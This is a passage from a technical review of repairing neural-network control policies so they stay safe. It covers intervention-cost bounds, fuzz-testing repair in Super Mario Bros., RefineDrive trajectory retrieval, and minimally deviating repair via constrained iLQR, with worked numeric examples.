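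The corrections also change abruptly from one state to the next. Suppose the controller lets the policy steer straight ahead when the car is 1.60 metres off centre, but replaces this with 8 degrees towards the middle at 1.62 metres. A neural network's output tends to vary smoothly, so the policy may learn to steer about 4 degrees in both places, which is more than the car needs at 1.60 metres and less than it needs at 1.62. Further rounds can fix the error at 1.62 metres, where the controller will intervene again, but not the one at 1.60, because the controller never corrects unnecessary steering.

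Averaging is more dangerous when there are two ways to avoid a hazard. If the controller swerves left around an obstacle in one run and right in another, a network trained on squared error may learn to steer straight ahead.

### What an intervention can cost

Zhou and colleagues motivate minimally deviating repair with the theorem described in the first section, which limits the added cost of running the policy with the safety controller to

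ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

The simpler limit, ε₁H, is much tighter even when repeated interventions are rare. For example, if H = 100 and the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions are ε₁ = 0.10, ε₂ = 0.05 and ε₃ = 0.02, the theorem's three terms are 10, 4.95 and 99. They add up to 113.95, which is more than the largest possible added cost of 100, while the simpler limit is 10.

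It becomes tighter still if one knows when interventions begin. After a first intervention at step t, only the H − t later states can differ from those of the original policy's run, so

added cost ≤ Σₜ P(first intervention at step t) × (H − t) ≤ ε₁H

If the first intervention in the example never comes before step 80, the added cost is at most 2. Later interventions do not raise this bound, because it already assumes the worst case for every state after the first intervention. The theorem assumes that the original policy is optimal, but the argument does not require this.

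The quadratic term arises because the proof counts the rest of the task separately for each intervention, so it counts some states more than once. In a 100-step task with interventions at steps 10, 20 and 30, the counts can reach 90, 80 and 70, or 240 in total, although only 90 states come after the first intervention.

Without further assumptions, ε₁H is the best possible limit. If one run in ten has an intervention at the first step that moves the system from states that cost 0 to states that cost 1 for the rest of the task, the added cost is exactly 0.10 × 100 = 10.

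Quadratic growth can return, but only if longer tasks also have more interventions. Suppose that the controller intervenes with a fixed probability p at each step. Then ε₁ = 1 − (1 − p)^H, which is close to pH when pH is small, and the limit ε₁H is close to pH². For p = 0.001:

| Steps, H | Probability of an intervention, ε₁ | Limit on added cost, ε₁H |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 0.181 | 36 |
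| 400 | 0.330 | 132 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 4,966 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 10,000 |

Doubling the task length from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the limit. Doubling it from 5,000 to 10,000 steps only doubles the limit, because by then nearly every run has an intervention and ε₁ can't grow further.

Which case applies depends on the task. A roundabout with one icy patch has one dangerous place however long the car drives afterwards, so ε₁ stays fixed. A delivery van that meets hazards at a steady rate is closer to the case in the table. Even for the van, the quadratic limit assumes that one intervention may spoil the rest of the journey. If the van is back to normal within 10 steps of each intervention, the added cost is at most 10 times the expected number of interventions, or 10pH, which is again linear in H.

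This weakens the paper's case against naive repair but doesn't refute it. Zhou and colleagues are right that a policy that copies the corrected system perfectly also copies its losses. In their mountain-car test, the naively repaired policy took about 7% longer than the original to reach the top. But the theorem gives no reason to expect these losses to become severe in long tasks.

It also gives no reason to prefer minimally deviating repair. The simpler argument applies to any new policy, with ε₁ as the probability that a run departs from what the original policy would have done. A retrained network will differ at least slightly in almost every run, whichever method trained it, so ε₁ is close to 1 for both methods and the limit is close to H. Separating them would require accounting for the size of the departures. The better argument against naive repair is that its controller has no preference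 among safe actions and the network also applies the corrections in states that did not need them.

Another limitation is that the theorem covers the policy with its safety controller, whereas repair aims for a policy that doesn't need one. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for robots with a recovery controller, includes a theorem that bounds a related gap in reward, between what is earned with the recovery controller and what the main policy would earn alone. This gap shrinks as the region in which the policy acts freely grows.

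### Finding safe trajectories by search

A safety controller needs a dynamics model, which some systems lack. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues instead obtain safe trajectories by trying actions in the environment (*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, 2024). They describe their work as the first to discuss policy repair for deep reinforcement learning, although Zhou and colleagues had already repaired a network trained by reinforcement learning in 2020.

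The main test is the video game Super Mario Bros., in which the unsafe event is losing a life. A search program first looks for one sequence of actions that finishes the level. Whenever Mario dies, it goes back to an earlier point and tries something else. These points make good test cases because they are close to danger and the search has found a safe way to continue from them. To test a policy, the program replays the successful sequence up to one of these points, then hands control to the policy for a fixed number of steps, with a 1% chance of a random action at each step.

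The next stage is fuzzing, a technique from software testing that generates large numbers of varied inputs. A genetic algorithm starts from the successful sequence and evolves a population of 100 action sequences over 50 generations. It inserts, replaces and removes actions, and joins the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. It favours sequences that earn a high reward or reach new states. The sequences that finish the level form a library of safe demonstrations.

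For each failed test, Tappler and colleagues select the library steps that are close to the point of failure. They compare only Mario's horizontal position, and include steps within the average distance he covers during a test. The policy is a network that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Repair training adds a loss term that pushes the demonstrated action's estimate above the others.

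To avoid a sudden change, they raise the library's share of the training examples gradually from zero to half. The other examples come at first from the unrepaired policy's own play. They also give the demonstration term a tenth of its usual weight. After this stage, the policy trains for another 5,000 games, still with half its examples from the library. They then test it again and, if necessary, repeat the repair with the old and new failures combined.

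Tappler and colleagues compared two rounds of repair with ordinary further training. They ran each method five times and gave both the same total number of games, including those used for fuzzing. On level 3, further training did not make the policy safer. The first round of repair brought failed tests close to zero, but the reward was low because Mario kept dying at a place the tests did not cover. They added demonstrations from around that place and restored the demonstration term to its full weight. The second round raised the reward and kept failures low.

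On level 4, the first round fixed most of the original failures but introduced new ones elsewhere, making the policy less safe overall. After the second round, one test still failed in three of the five runs.

They also repaired a policy for a simple maze with lava. The text gives a failure rate of 0.16 before repair and 0.0062 after, but the chart's axis ends at 0.03, so the first figure may be a misprint for 0.016. If so, repair reduced failures by a factor of about 2.6, not 26.

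This method doesn't select demonstrations that resemble the original policy's behaviour. The genetic algorithm doesn't use the policy, and two steps can share a horizontal position even when Mario is on the ground in one and in mid-jump in the other. The gradual mixing and the reduced weight restrain the training, but they don't bring the trajectories closer to the policy's behaviour. On level 4 this restraint was evidently not enough, since Tappler and colleagues attribute the new failures to how much the policy changed. The method also needs the task's reward, both for the genetic algorithm and for training, so it doesn't suit someone who has only a finished network.

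### Retrieving safe trajectories from human driving

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for corrections close to the policy's original plan. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and text and produces a driving plan. Here the plan consists of eight positions and headings over the next four seconds.

They first run the policy on its training scenes and use a simulator to pick out the plans that cause a collision or leave the road. For each failed plan τ⁻, they search a bank of trajectories that human drivers produced in other scenes. A trajectory becomes a candidate only if the simulator shows that, in the present scene, it would avoid an at-fault collision, stay on the road, and keep a safe time gap to a possible collision. Among the candidates, they want the one with the smallest distance

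d(τ, τ⁻) = ‖z(τ) − z(τ⁻)‖

where z(τ) lists the positions and headings along the trajectory, rescaled so that they are comparable.

To save time, they sort the bank into clusters of similar movements in advance. The search starts in the failed plan's cluster, tries the trajectories there from nearest to farthest, and stops at the first safe one. It moves on to other clusters only if the first has none. The result is therefore close to the failed plan but may not be the closest safe trajectory. For example, on a number line with a cluster boundary at 5, a failed plan at 4.9 would get a safe trajectory at 1 from its own cluster rather than one at 5.2 from the next. If the search runs out of trajectories or time, they leave the failure uncorrected rather than add the least-bad action to the training data.

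During training, the model is given the scene and its own failed plan, and learns to produce a short diagnosis followed by the correction. When deployed, it is given only the scene and plans directly.

Sun and colleagues tested whether corrections work better when they are close to the policy's own plan. On a driving benchmark with a maximum score of 100, the original policy scored 87.7. Training on what the human driver did in each failed scene raised this to 88.2, and training on the retrieved corrections raised it to 88.6. The retrieved trajectories were slightly worse than the human ones, with an average score of 95.4 against 95.8, so better examples can't explain the extra gain. The result fits the idea that a policy learns more easily from a small change to its own plan. But the 0.4-point difference is small, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary across repeated training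 runs.

After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the policy trained on retrieved corrections and the one trained on human trajectories had almost equal overall scores (91.7 and 91.6). The policy trained on retrieved corrections was better at avoiding at-fault collisions (98.7 against 98.1) but made less progress along its route (87.2 against 89).

The method looks for a safe trajectory close to each failed plan, but the correction training has no term that compares the new policy with the old one in scenes the old policy handled well. The search is also limited to trajectories in the bank. If the smallest safe change to a plan would move it 20 centimetres to the left, and no human driver in the bank drove that way, the policy will learn from a larger change.

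## Optimising the trajectories to stay close to the original policy

Minimally deviating repair computes small corrections instead of searching for them in a bank of recorded trajectories. It starts from the safe trajectories that naive repair produced and adjusts their states and actions to be as close as possible to what the original policy would have done, while keeping the trajectories safe.

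### Measuring closeness

Zhou and colleagues derive their measure of closeness from probability. Imagine that the original policy π_θ₀ were slightly noisy, so that in state x it took an action drawn from a bell curve centred on π_θ₀(x) with standard deviation σ. This noisy policy could produce any sequence of actions, but some sequences would be far more likely than others. If the noise at each step is independent, the likelihood of a whole trajectory is proportional to

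∏ₜ exp( −‖uₜ − π_θ₀(xₜ)‖² / 2σ² )

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = constant − J/σ², where J = ½ Σₜ ‖uₜ − π_θ₀(xₜ)‖²

The most likely safe trajectory is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared action differences. The noise serves only to derive J and is not added to the policy. Its size does not affect which trajectory is best, because dividing every J by the same σ² leaves their order unchanged.

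However, using the same σ for every component of the action does matter. If a car's action consists of an acceleration in metres per second squared and a steering angle in radians, a difference of 0.2 in either adds 0.02 to J. An extra 0.2 m/s² is barely noticeable, while 0.2 radians is more than 11 degrees of steering. An engineer should therefore divide each component by its typical size before comparing them.

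### A three-step example

Suppose a machine moves along a line, and its next state is x + u, where x is its current state and u is the action. It starts at 0, the original policy always chooses u = 1, and x may not exceed 2.5 during the three steps. The original policy would take the machine to 3. A safety controller that intervenes at the last moment allows the first two actions and cuts the third to 0.5.

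| Trajectory | Actions | States | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 (unsafe) | 0 |
| Last-moment override | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 2, 2.5 | 0.125 |
| Closest safe trajectory | 5/6, 5/6, 5/6 | 0, 0.83, 1.67, 2.5 | 0.042 |

The three actions may add up to at most 2.5, so any safe trajectory has to cut at least 0.5 from the original total of 3. Cutting one action by c adds ½c² to J, so each further bit of cutting adds more than the last. The override makes the whole cut at the third step. Moving some of it to the earlier steps lowers J until all three cuts are equal at 1/6. J is then 3 × ½ × (1/6)² = 1/24, or about 0.042, a third of its value for the override. If σ is 0.2, the noisy policy is about eight times as likely to produce this trajectory as the override's.

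The cuts are equal only because each action moves the final state by the same amount. When the actions are a car's accelerations, earlier ones affect the final position more because the change in speed has longer to act. If the three actions move the final position by 3, 2 and 1 units per unit of acceleration, the best cuts are in the same proportion. Bringing the final position back by 0.5 then takes cuts of about 0.107, 0.071 and 0.036. The penalty for deviating from the original policy is 0.009, a fourteenth of the penalty for making the whole correction at the last step. This advantage over a late override grows as early actions have more effect on the final position.

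The result also depends on squaring the differences. If J only counted disagreements, as the formal definition does, the override would be better, because it changes only one action, while the optimum changes all three. Squaring suits steering and braking, but makes less sense for a policy that chooses between separate options, such as opening or closing a valve.

### Linking the parameters to the states

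In the example, one can choose the actions directly. Repair has to change the policy's parameters θ, which is harder because closeness depends directly on θ, while the safety condition φ(x) ≤ 0 depends on the states and does not contain θ. One can evaluate closeness at a given state by comparing the actions of the old and new policies. But θ affects the states only through a whole run, since a new weight changes the first action, which changes the second state, which changes the second action, and so on.

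Zhou and colleagues connect the two by treating the policy as linear near the current trajectory. Suppose that the current policy, π_θ, takes action u in state x. If the state changes by a small amount δx and the parameters by δθ, the action changes by approximately

δu ≈ K δx + G δθ

The matrix K is the policy's Jacobian with respect to the state, which means that it gives the change in each component of the action per unit change in each component of the state. G does the same for the parameters. Rearranging gives

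δu − K δx ≈ G δθ

The left-hand side now contains only changes to the trajectory. K δx is the part of the action change that the current policy would make anyway because the state has changed, and the new parameters must produce the rest. For example, suppose a policy steers 2 degrees further towards the middle for every extra 10 centimetres off centre. If the new trajectory is 5 centimetres further out and steers 3 degrees further towards the middle, the current policy accounts for 1 degree and the new parameters must account for the other 2.

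The optimiser can therefore search for changes to states and actions, and leave the parameters to a later training step. Let g = π_θ(x) − π_θ₀(x), the current difference between the two policies' actions. After the change in parameters, the difference at x is about g + G δθ, so the cost is

½‖g + δu − K δx‖²

This is the standard Gauss–Newton form, which makes the difference linear and then squares it. The whole problem, for each safe nominal trajectory of H steps, is to find the changes that minimise

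Σₜ ½‖gₜ + δuₜ − Kₜ δxₜ‖²

subject to

δx₀ = 0

δxₜ₊₁ = Aₜ δxₜ + Bₜ δuₜ for t = 0, …, H − 1

φ(xₜ + δxₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 0, …, H

Here Aₜ and Bₜ are the derivatives of the dynamics model f with respect to the state and the action. Zhou and colleagues do not include the condition δx₀ = 0, but the problem needs it to keep the optimiser from making the task easier by changing the initial state. They also omit limits on the actions, although a real car's steering and braking are limited. These limits are easy to add as constraints.

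The optimisation can change each action independently, whereas a network has to produce all the actions from one set of parameters. The optimised trajectory may therefore be closer to the original policy than any trajectory the network can produce. The constraints also apply only to the trajectories in the set, and do not directly cover other starting states.

### The cost as printed

The cost that Zhou and colleagues print is different, and the preprint, the accepted manuscript and the published conference paper all give the same matrices. Multiplied out, they amount to

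gᵀ(δu − K δx) + ¼[gᵀ(δu + K δx)]²

The standard form, apart from a constant, is

gᵀ(δu − K δx) + ½‖δu − K δx‖²

The plus sign in the paper's quadratic term does not follow from its linearisation, where the expression is always δu − K δx. The correct substitution would also give a factor of ½ instead of ¼.

A more serious error is in the curvature, the part of the cost that penalises large changes. The paper uses ggᵀ, the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. Gauss–Newton instead uses the derivative of the action difference, which for this cost gives a curvature that doesn't depend on g. The paper's version also has inconsistent units, since the printed linear term has units of action squared and the quadratic term has units of action to the fourth power.

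Where the two policies agree, g is zero, so the printed cost is zero however much the action changes. In the three-step example, the override agrees with the original policy at the first two steps, so changing those actions would not add to the printed cost. Taking K = 0 for simplicity, one minimum of the printed cost replaces the override's actions with −1, −1 and 4.5. This is safe, since the machine ends at 2.5, but J rises from 0.125 to 10.125. When actions have several components, the printed cost also ignores any change at right angles to g. For example, a policy that differs from the original only in its steering could brake hard without adding to the printed cost.

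Zhou and colleagues report that their repaired policies performed more like the original than the naively repaired ones did, so their program may have used a different objective function or kept the changes small. They don't explain this. Anyone implementing the method should use the standard form.

The standard form needs one adjustment as well. It compares the new policy with the original at the states of the nominal trajectory, but the new trajectory passes through different states. Suppose that naive repair has taught the policy to copy the override exactly. Close to the limit the policy then chooses u = 2.5 − x, so at x = 2 its Jacobian is K = −1 and g = −0.5. The cost of the third step is

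½(−0.5 + δu₂ + δx₂)²

The sum δu₂ + δx₂ is the change in the final position, which cannot be positive because the machine already ends at the limit. This step therefore adds at least 0.125 to the objective whatever the earlier steps are, and the optimiser leaves the override unchanged.

The remedy is to replace K with K₀, the Jacobian of the original policy:

½‖g + δu − K₀ δx‖²

This approximates the difference at the new states, which J measures. The original action in the example never changes, so K₀ = 0 and the optimum is still 5/6 three times. This version is also closer to the formal definition, which averages over those states.

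### One pass of constrained iLQR

Zhou and colleagues solve the problem with constrained iLQR, which Chen, Zhan and Tomizuka, in *Constrained Iterative LQR for On-Road Autonomous Driving Motion Planning*, introduced in 2017 for planning the movements of self-driving cars. The name comes from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a method that solves control problems exactly when the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and there are no constraints. Constrained iLQR turns a harder problem into a series of these easy ones. One pass goes as follows:

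1. Take the nominal trajectory and approximate the dynamics around it by a linear function.
2. Convert each constraint into a penalty that grows as the trajectory approaches or crosses the limit, and approximate the total cost by a quadratic function.
3. Work backwards from the last step to the first, calculating the best change of action at each step. The answer is a rule, δuₜ = kₜ + Lₜ δxₜ, which also gives the adjustment to make if the state has moved.
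4. Run forwards from the starting state through the full dynamics model using these rules. The result becomes the nominal trajectory for the next pass.

The three-step example shows why the calculation goes backwards. Treat the limit as a position the machine must not pass and will just reach. At the last step, the best action from state x is 2.5 − x, which differs from the original action by x − 1.5 and therefore costs ½(x − 1.5)². At the second step, the machine has to balance the cost of the current action against this later one:

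minimise over u: ½(u − 1)² + ½(x + u − 1.5)²

The solution is u = (2.5 − x)/2, which divides the remaining room equally between the last two steps. The same calculation at the first step gives u = (2.5 − x)/3. Starting from x = 0, these rules give u = 5/6 at every step. If something pushes the machine to x = 1 after the first action, they give 0.75 for each of the other two.

A large change can take the trajectory to a place where the approximations are poor. The usual safeguard is a line search, which tries the full change first and then smaller fractions of it until the true cost falls.

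Each pass handles the steps one at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the trajectory. Chen, Zhan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Autonomous Driving Motion Planning With Constrained Iterative LQR*, planned eight seconds of driving, or 40 steps, in an average of 0.14 to 0.22 seconds on a laptop. In one scenario, their planner was much faster than a general-purpose solver on the same problem. You (2022), in *Real Time Motion Planning Using Constrained Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator*, tested an iLQR planner in real time, both in a simulator and on an automated vehicle. Speed matters less for repair because the trajectories can be computed before the policy goes back into service.

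### Why the nominal trajectory should be safe

If the nominal trajectory is safe, leaving it unchanged satisfies every constraint, because δx = 0 and δu = 0 satisfy the linear dynamics and each state still meets φ(x) ≤ 0. The problem therefore always has at least one feasible solution, and the best one has an objective value no higher than the nominal trajectory's. Zhou and colleagues start from naive repair's trajectories for this reason. The original policy's trajectory is unsafe, so leaving it unchanged would violate the safety constraint, and there might be no small change that makes it safe.

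Starting from a safe trajectory also reduces the number of passes the optimiser needs. Suppose it starts instead from the original actions in the example, which end at x = 3, and uses the penalty exp(50φ) with φ = x − 2.5. The penalty at the final state is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which is far larger than the rest of the cost. Each pass approximates the exponential by a quadratic and minimises the result, which lowers φ by only about 1/50, so the optimiser would need around 25 passes just to reach the limit.

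### Penalties that permit small violations

Chen and colleagues' 2017 method uses an exponential penalty, q₁ exp(q₂φ), whose derivatives are easy to calculate. Zhou and colleagues' penalty, described in the previous section, has the same form, with q₁ = 1. It penalises violations heavily but does not rule them out.

Whether a violation occurs depends on the penalty's slope at the limit, which is q₁q₂. In the example, the original policy pushes the final position outwards, and resisting that push adds a cost of 1/6 per unit of distance at the optimum. If q₁q₂ is less than 1/6, the optimiser can lower the total cost by crossing the limit slightly. If q₁q₂ is larger, the machine stops short of the limit and corrects more than it needs to.

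A logarithmic penalty, −(1/t) log(−φ), rises to infinity at the constraint limit, so no trajectory with a finite cost can cross it. Chen and colleagues switched to this penalty in 2019 because the exponential one could not guarantee the constraints and was hard to tune. Their method solves the problem with a small t, then repeatedly increases t and solves it again from the last solution, so that the penalty affects safe trajectories less and less. The line search also rejects any change that would break a constraint.

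The logarithm is undefined in unsafe states, so this method needs a starting point strictly inside the safe set. A safety controller that intervenes only as much as necessary may not provide one. The override in the example ends exactly at 2.5, where φ = 0 and the penalty is infinite, so the safety controller would have to stop the machine a little earlier, for instance at 2.49.

*Real-Time Spatial Trajectory Planning for Urban Environments Using Dynamic Optimization* (2023) notes that barrier penalties need tuning and cause numerical problems when the optimisation starts from an unsafe trajectory. It instead proposes the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a linear penalty on the violation, weighted by a multiplier, and a moderate quadratic penalty. The method increases the multiplier after each solution that still violates the constraint. The next table shows all three methods applied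 to the final position in the example, where the limit is 2.5.

| Penalty | Final position |
|---|---|
| Exponential, q₁ = 1, q₂ = 50 | 2.390 |
| Exponential, q₁ = 0.001, q₂ = 50 | 2.523 |
| Logarithmic, t = 10 | 2.148 |
| Logarithmic, t = 1,000 | 2.494 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, first solution | 2.516 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, second solution | 2.5005 |

In the augmented Lagrangian rows, the multiplier starts at zero and the quadratic penalty is 5φ². The method gets close to the limit quickly, but from the unsafe side, so an engineer would still have to add a small margin.

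Raising q₂ makes the exponential penalty more like a wall. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) keeps a variable between −1 and 1 by adding exp[q(x − 1)] + exp[q(−1 − x)] to the cost. Raising q from 10 to 50 lowers this penalty from about 0.37 to 0.007 at x = 0.9 and raises it from 2.7 to 148 at x = 1.1. The drawback is that the gradient then changes sharply near the limit, so the quadratic approximation is accurate only for tiny steps.

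Settings that work in one situation may not suit another. *Safe Planning for Self-Driving Via Adaptive Constrained ILQR* (2020) gives its exponential penalties large weights so that they dominate the other costs, and notes that the original method needs different weights for different driving scenarios. It therefore calculates some of its weights from the other vehicle's speed and the difference between the two vehicles' states. For repair, the simplest protection is to check the optimised trajectories against φ, as the previous section suggested for recorded trajectories.

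### How far ahead to optimise

The optimiser can spread a correction only over the steps it plans. In the three-step example, it could plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again.

| Steps considered | Actions | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 5/6, 5/6, 5/6 | 0.042 |

With a one-step horizon, the optimiser reproduces the last-moment override. Each extra step lowers the penalty for deviating from the original policy, but by less than the one before, because the penalty for a correction of fixed size spread over n steps is proportional to 1/n.

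Zhou and colleagues note that each recorded trajectory can be optimised in full before training. In their experiments, they instead planned repeatedly over a short horizon, each time simulating the policy a few steps ahead from the current state to get a nominal trajectory. Replanning adapts to what actually happens, but the short horizon gives up some of the benefit of correcting early. The linear approximation and the dynamics model both tend to become less accurate over longer horizons, so the longest horizon isn't always the best.

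### Curved limits and obstacles

The problem is easy to solve when the set of allowed changes is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the set. A lane on a straight road, for example, is convex. Zhou and colleagues point out that the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem when the constraints are convex, but that the problem can be NP-hard with non-convex constraints. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-hard problems.

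An obstacle makes the safe set non-convex, because a car can pass on the left or the right but not through the middle. Chen and colleagues' 2017 method surrounds each obstacle with an ellipse and replaces its curved edge with a straight line near the nominal trajectory. If the nominal trajectory passes on the left, the car has to stay to the left of that line. This keeps the car clear of the obstacle, since the whole ellipse lies on the other side, but it rules out every route on the right.

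The optimiser therefore never compares the two sides. Chen and colleagues proved in 2019 that their logarithmic version converges to a local optimum, a trajectory that no small change can improve. They also observed that every starting trajectory that went left ended as a left-hand overtake. In repair, the safety controller's choice of side can become permanent for the same reason. Suppose an obstacle and its margin extend 1 metre to each side, and the original policy aims 20 centimetres to the right of its centre. Passing on the right requires a shift of 0.8 metres, compared with 1.2 metres on the left. If the penalty grows with the square of the shift, a trajectory that starts on the left ends with a penalty 2.25 times as large as necessary. Running the optimiser once from each side and keeping the result with the lower penalty avoids this.

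Replacing a curved limit with a straight line can also allow violations. For example, a car may have to stay within 20 metres of the centre of a roundabout. The straight-line version of this limit touches the circle at one point, and a car that moves 2 metres along the line from there is about 10 centimetres outside the circle. The next pass uses a new line and reduces the error, but a method that stopped after one pass would keep it.

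Simplified shapes also need checking. Chen and colleagues account for the car's own size by lengthening both axes of the ellipse by the radius of a circle that covers part of the car. They acknowledge that the result is slightly smaller than the true safe boundary and treat the difference as negligible. For an ellipse that extends 4 metres lengthways and 2 metres sideways from its centre, and a circle with a radius of 1 metre, the gap is at most about 4 centimetres. The margin should still cover this gap, because positions inside it would be wrongly counted as safe.

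### When the dynamics model is wrong

The optimiser relies on the dynamics model to predict the effects of its changes to the nominal trajectory. Errors in the model matter less if the nominal trajectory was recorded on the real system, because the recording already reflects the true dynamics and the model only has to predict how the new trajectory will differ from it.

Suppose that in the three-step example each unit of action actually moves the machine by 1.2, but the model assumes 1. Planning from scratch with this model gives three actions of 5/6, and the machine ends at 3.0, far beyond the limit. If the optimiser instead starts from a recorded run with actions 1, 1 and 0.083, the machine's recorded final position is 2.5. According to the model, the changes to these actions must add up to no more than zero to stay within the limit, so the optimiser spreads the same total evenly and chooses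 0.694 for each action. The machine again ends at 2.5, because the model correctly treats the three actions as having equal effects, even though it underestimates the size of those effects.

The protection is weaker when the model's errors are larger at some steps than at others. If only the third action has the larger effect, a safe recording might contain the actions 1, 1 and 0.417. The optimiser evens these out to 0.806 each, which shifts movement to the third step, where the model underestimates it. The machine then ends at 2.578, so the optimiser has turned a safe trajectory into an unsafe one, although planning from scratch would have been worse, at 2.667.

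The driving experiment by Zhou and colleagues has an error of this uneven kind. The car crosses a frictionless patch, like ice, but the bicycle model calculates the change of heading from speed and steering angle alone, so it predicts that steering works as well on the ice as anywhere else. The repaired policy still brought the car back into its lane without help from the safety controller. One likely reason is that the requirement allows five seconds for the return, so much of the recovery can happen after the car leaves the ice, when the model is roughly right again. Replanning from the car's actual state would also have kept errors from building up. The experiment used only one approximate model and one slippery patch, so it cannot show how large an error the method tolerates.

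A safety margin m protects against moderate errors by replacing φ(x) ≤ 0 with φ(x) ≤ −m. In the example, the cost becomes (0.5 + m)²/6, so a margin of 0.1 raises it from 0.042 to 0.06. If the recorded trajectory also satisfies this margin and ends at 2.4, the optimised run with the misjudged third step ends at 2.489, just inside the true limit. The unchanged recording is an allowed solution only if it satisfies the margin, so the safety controller needs a margin at least as large as the optimiser's.

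The right margin depends on how far the system may stray from its plan. Tube-based methods plan for a band around the trajectory, wide enough to contain the expected disturbances, and keep the whole band safe. *Constrained Iterative LQG for Real-Time Chance-Constrained Gaussian Belief Space Planning* (Chen, Shimizu and colleagues) extends constrained iLQR to disturbed dynamics and noisy sensors, using constraints that limit the probability of a violation. If the error in the final position is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, a margin of about 0.16 keeps the probability of crossing the limit at 5%. That is enough for random errors that average out to zero, but if the model always overestimates grip, the margin must also cover all of the resulting error.

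## Training the policy on the optimised trajectories

The optimiser produces a list of states and actions. The next step is to turn this list into a policy for the machine by finding parameters θ that reproduce those actions. Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to do this.

### Two ways to update the parameters

One way reuses the linear approximation from the previous section, δu − K δx ≈ G δθ. The optimiser has already chosen δx and δu, so the only unknown is δθ. Each step of each trajectory contributes one equation per component of the action. Usually no δθ satisfies them all, so the practical version is a least-squares problem:

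minimise over δθ: Σₜ ‖Gₜ δθ − (δuₜ − Kₜ δxₜ)‖² + λ‖δθ‖²

The λ term is a standard addition that Zhou and colleagues do not include. It matters when there are more parameters than equations. In the mountain-car task, 20 runs of about 85 steps give roughly 1,700 equations, while a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 4,417 parameters. Many different parameter changes can then fit the equations equally well, and adding the λ term leads to a small one.

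The other way is distillation, or ordinary supervised learning. It shifts every recorded pair (x, u) to (x + δx, u + δu), then trains the current policy to output the new action at the new state.

Supervised learning and the linear equations give different results for the machine from the previous section, which moves from x to x + u, starts at 0 and must not pass 2.5 in three steps. Suppose its current policy is u = 1 − 0.2x, which ends safely at 2.44. The optimised actions are 5/6 at every step, so the constant has to fall by 0.167 and the slope has to rise by 0.2. Supervised learning on the shifted pairs gives exactly these changes. The linear equations with λ = 0 give −0.172 and 0.184, because they leave out the product of the change in slope and the change in state. The resulting policy ends at 2.445, so it corrects slightly more than needed.

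The linear solution suits a small policy and a small correction, where it takes one calculation and needs no learning rate. For a network with a million parameters, the usual matrix for this calculation would have a trillion entries, so supervised learning is the natural choice. Supervised learning also works better for large corrections. Zhou and colleagues do not say which method produced their results.

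### Why safe examples can produce an unsafe policy

Suppose an engineer skips the optimisation and fits a straight line, u = a + bx, to the override trajectory, which has states 0, 1 and 2 and actions 1, 1 and 0.5. The best fit is u = 1.083 − 0.25x.

| Step | Recorded state | Recorded action | State in the policy's own run | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.083 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.813 |
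| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.896 | 0.609 |
| End | 2.5 | | 2.505 | |

The policy ends at about 2.505, past the limit, even though every training example came from a safe run. The line cannot pass through all three points, so the policy makes errors. Its first error changes the states in which it has to act next, a small example of compounding error in imitation learning.

Repeating the naive repair reduces the overshoot slowly, from 0.0052 to 0.0027 and then to 0.0018. In each round, the safety controller trims the last action so that the machine stops at 2.5, and the engineer adds the new run to the pool and fits the line again. A safety margin works faster. If the controller stops the machine at 2.4, the fitted policy ends at 2.409, which is past the controller's limit but well within the real one.

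The optimised trajectory is easier to copy. A constant policy, u = 5/6, fits it exactly and ends exactly at the limit of 2.5. If the machine starts at 0.05 instead of 0, the same policy ends at 2.55, past the limit. Because the data contain only one action, the policy has not learned to slow down when it is ahead of the plan. The feedback rules from constrained iLQR can supply the missing examples. From 0.05 they give three actions of 0.817, and the machine stops at 2.5. An engineer can add states on either side of the trajectory and label them with these rules with almost no extra effort.

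Conflicts between trajectories are harder to remove. Suppose the machine sometimes starts at 5/6 with three steps still to run. The closest safe trajectory then uses three actions of 0.556. But a run that starts at 0 also reaches 5/6 after one step, and its best action there is 0.833. The policy's only input is the position, so it gives the same action in both cases. If the policy is a straight line fitted to both trajectories, a run from 0 ends at 2.18, which is needlessly cautious, and a run from 5/6 ends at 2.80, which is unsafe.

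The same input has two different labels, so a more flexible network would not resolve this. Either giving the policy the number of remaining steps or choosing trajectories that one policy can follow would resolve it. For example, the policy u = (2.5 − x)/2 always covers half the remaining distance and never crosses the limit from either start.

### The outer loop

Because training can undo what the optimiser achieved, Zhou and colleagues put both inside a loop that tests each new policy:

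1. Run naive repair on the original policy until the safety controller no longer intervenes. If this fails, stop and report failure.
2. Optimise the resulting safe trajectories, Γᵢ, to bring them closer to the original policy.
3. Update the parameters by either method.
4. Run naive repair again, starting from the updated policy. If it cannot produce a safe set of trajectories, return the policy from the previous round.
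5. Add up J, the previous section's measure of deviation from the original policy, over the new trajectories. If the total has changed by no more than ε, return the new policy. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

Step 4 leaves the updated policy unchanged if it needs no interventions. Otherwise, naive repair trains it on the safety controller's late, abrupt corrections, which can bring back the behaviour that the optimiser removed. A policy fitted to a trajectory that ends exactly on the limit will trigger an intervention after the slightest error. Giving the optimiser a somewhat larger margin than the safety controller leaves room for such errors.

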